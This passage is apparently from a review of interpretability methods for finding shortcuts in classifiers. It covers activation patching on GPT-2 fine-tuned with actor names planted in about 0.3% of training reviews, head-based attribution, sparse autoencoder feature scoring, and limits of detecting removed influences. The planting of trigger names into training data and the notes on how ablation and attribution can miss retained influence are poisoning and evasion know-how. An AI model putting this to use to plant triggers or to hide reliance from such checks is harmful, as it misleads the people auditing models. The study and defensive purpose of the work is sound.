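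Training a mask can also teach a network a different decision rule that uses only the remaining weights. Meissner and colleagues cite earlier work in which training only masks on a pretrained BERT worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Better performance on conflicting pairs after twelve epochs of mask training therefore would not prove that the deleted weights had contained the network's old rule.

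### Finding the heads that act on a shortcut

Activation patching locates a shortcut more precisely, by copying the output of one part of the network from one run into another. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a version of it on GPT-2, a left-to-right language model that they had fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, using a "Good" actor only in positive reviews and a "Bad" actor only in negative ones.

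Putting a misleading name into test reviews lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3% on positive reviews and from 69.9% to 33.4% on negative ones, an average drop of 33 points across the two labels. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

They then looked for the parts responsible, using 200 positive reviews:

1. Run the model on a review that contains the Bad actor's name.
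2. Run it again with a random name of the same length and gender, and store the output of every attention head and feed-forward layer.
3. Return to the original review, replace one part's output with the stored one, and record the change in the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one label minus its score for the other.

Patching one head in the last layer had by far the largest effect, followed by two heads in the layer before it. Eshuijs and colleagues call these Label Heads because their output directly changes the predicted label. With a second round of patching, they traced the information these heads use mainly to the first feed-forward layer, which apparently adds what the model has learned about the name.

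As a check, they copied only this chain of parts from a run with the Bad actor into a run with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so a substantial part of the effect travels by other routes.

Switching off the Label Heads cut the average accuracy drop from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point, so the heads did little else for the task. The Bad actor's name now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the Good actor's name still lowered it on negative reviews by 11.3. This difference may be because the patching search had used only the Bad actor.

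Eshuijs and colleagues also turned the finding into an attribution method, head-based token attribution. It selects the heads whose output most favors one label, then scores each input token i:

HTA(i) = Σ_heads A_i × LD(x_i W_VO)

A_i is the head's attention from the last token to token i, x_i is the vector at token i, and W_VO is the matrix the head applies to that vector before passing it on. LD is the resulting logit difference. The score therefore combines how much the head takes from a token with what that token contributes, whereas attention weights alone leave out the contribution. Computing the score takes one run of the network, compared with 3,000 for LIME in the tests. Head-based attribution and LIME both separated planted names from random names better than integrated gradients did, and head-based attribution usually separated them by a wider margin than LIME.

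The method credits the position a head reads from, which may not be the word that supplied the information. If a model stores the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop, the full stop gets the score. This would be a serious problem for measuring reliance on word overlap, because BERT's layers mix information from both questions.

Patching could work for word overlap if the pairs are carefully chosen. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" have an overlap of 1 but are not paraphrases. Replacing "bad" with "evil" in the second question lowers the overlap to 0.83, and the pair is still not a paraphrase. A researcher could copy each head's output from the "evil" run into the "bad" run and look for heads where this lowers the paraphrase probability. Those heads might also be necessary for recognizing true paraphrases, so the test would have to measure accuracy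 on true paraphrases too.

A null result from switching off a head is also ambiguous. Eshuijs and colleagues note that later heads can compensate for a missing one, so a debiased classifier might show no effect either because it doesn't rely on the shortcut or because another head compensated.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A head or a direction may mix several kinds of information. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a vector h as a combination of a few directions from a very large set:

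h ≈ Σ_j a_j d_j

Each direction d_j is a feature, and a_j is its activation, which is zero for most features on any text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing. To test a feature, a researcher sets its activation to zero (ablation) or adds to it (steering), rebuilds the vector, and runs the rest of the network. The baseline should be the network's output when the vector is rebuilt without the edit, because rebuilding alone introduces some error.

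With tens of thousands of features, researchers need a quick way to pick those worth testing. Many choose features whose activation correlates with the behavior of interest. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this can fail, because researchers can learn from ordinary inputs only how the output responds to the variation those inputs contain. In one case, Gemma 2 completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. Matching the size of two interventions is a sensible control, but size alone does not predict their effects.

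The alternative is to estimate an edit's effect by multiplying the planned edit by the gradient of the model's output. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation raises the log-odds by 0.3, ablating the feature should lower the log-odds by about 0.6. Across four combinations of model and autoencoder, this method correctly predicted the direction of ablation effects in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. Those percentages exclude ablations with no effect, so they do not show whether the method can identify features that the model ignores.

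In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report much weaker results using GPT-2, an autoencoder with 32,768 features, and film-review sentences. With a small neural network as the probe, the attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. However, the attribution scores had correlations of at most 0.28 with the size of steering effects and did not reliably predict the direction of those effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

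The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they attributed different outputs. Guo and colleagues took gradients of the language model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed attributed the output of a separate probe trained to predict sentiment from the features, then compared the attribution scores with effects on GPT-2. For a paraphrase classifier, attributing the classifier's own log-odds is safer.

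### Detecting that an influence has gone

Xie and Al-Moubayed's other experiment is directly relevant to debiasing. They changed the sentiment of sentences, either by adding a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence or by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether attribution ranked the features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen others. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, where 0.5 is random guessing. The best score was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions.

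GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the edits had an effect that attribution did not trace. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Their design may also have favored additions, because they read the features at the last token, which was part of the added clause, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence.

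After debiasing, a score near zero for a shortcut could mean that the classifier no longer relies on it, or that the method misses real changes. Xie and Al-Moubayed likewise warn that a feature may still carry the influence even when an ablation has no effect.

If an intervention has almost no effect on the debiased classifier, researchers should check that it could have detected reliance. The same intervention should first have a clear effect on the ordinary paraphrase classifier, larger than the effect of intervening on random directions or heads. Researchers should also test it on classifiers trained with planted shortcuts of different strengths, to see how small an effect it can detect. Since debiasing can move information to other parts of the network, they would have to search for the relevant directions or heads again in the debiased classifier, instead of testing only those found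 in the original.
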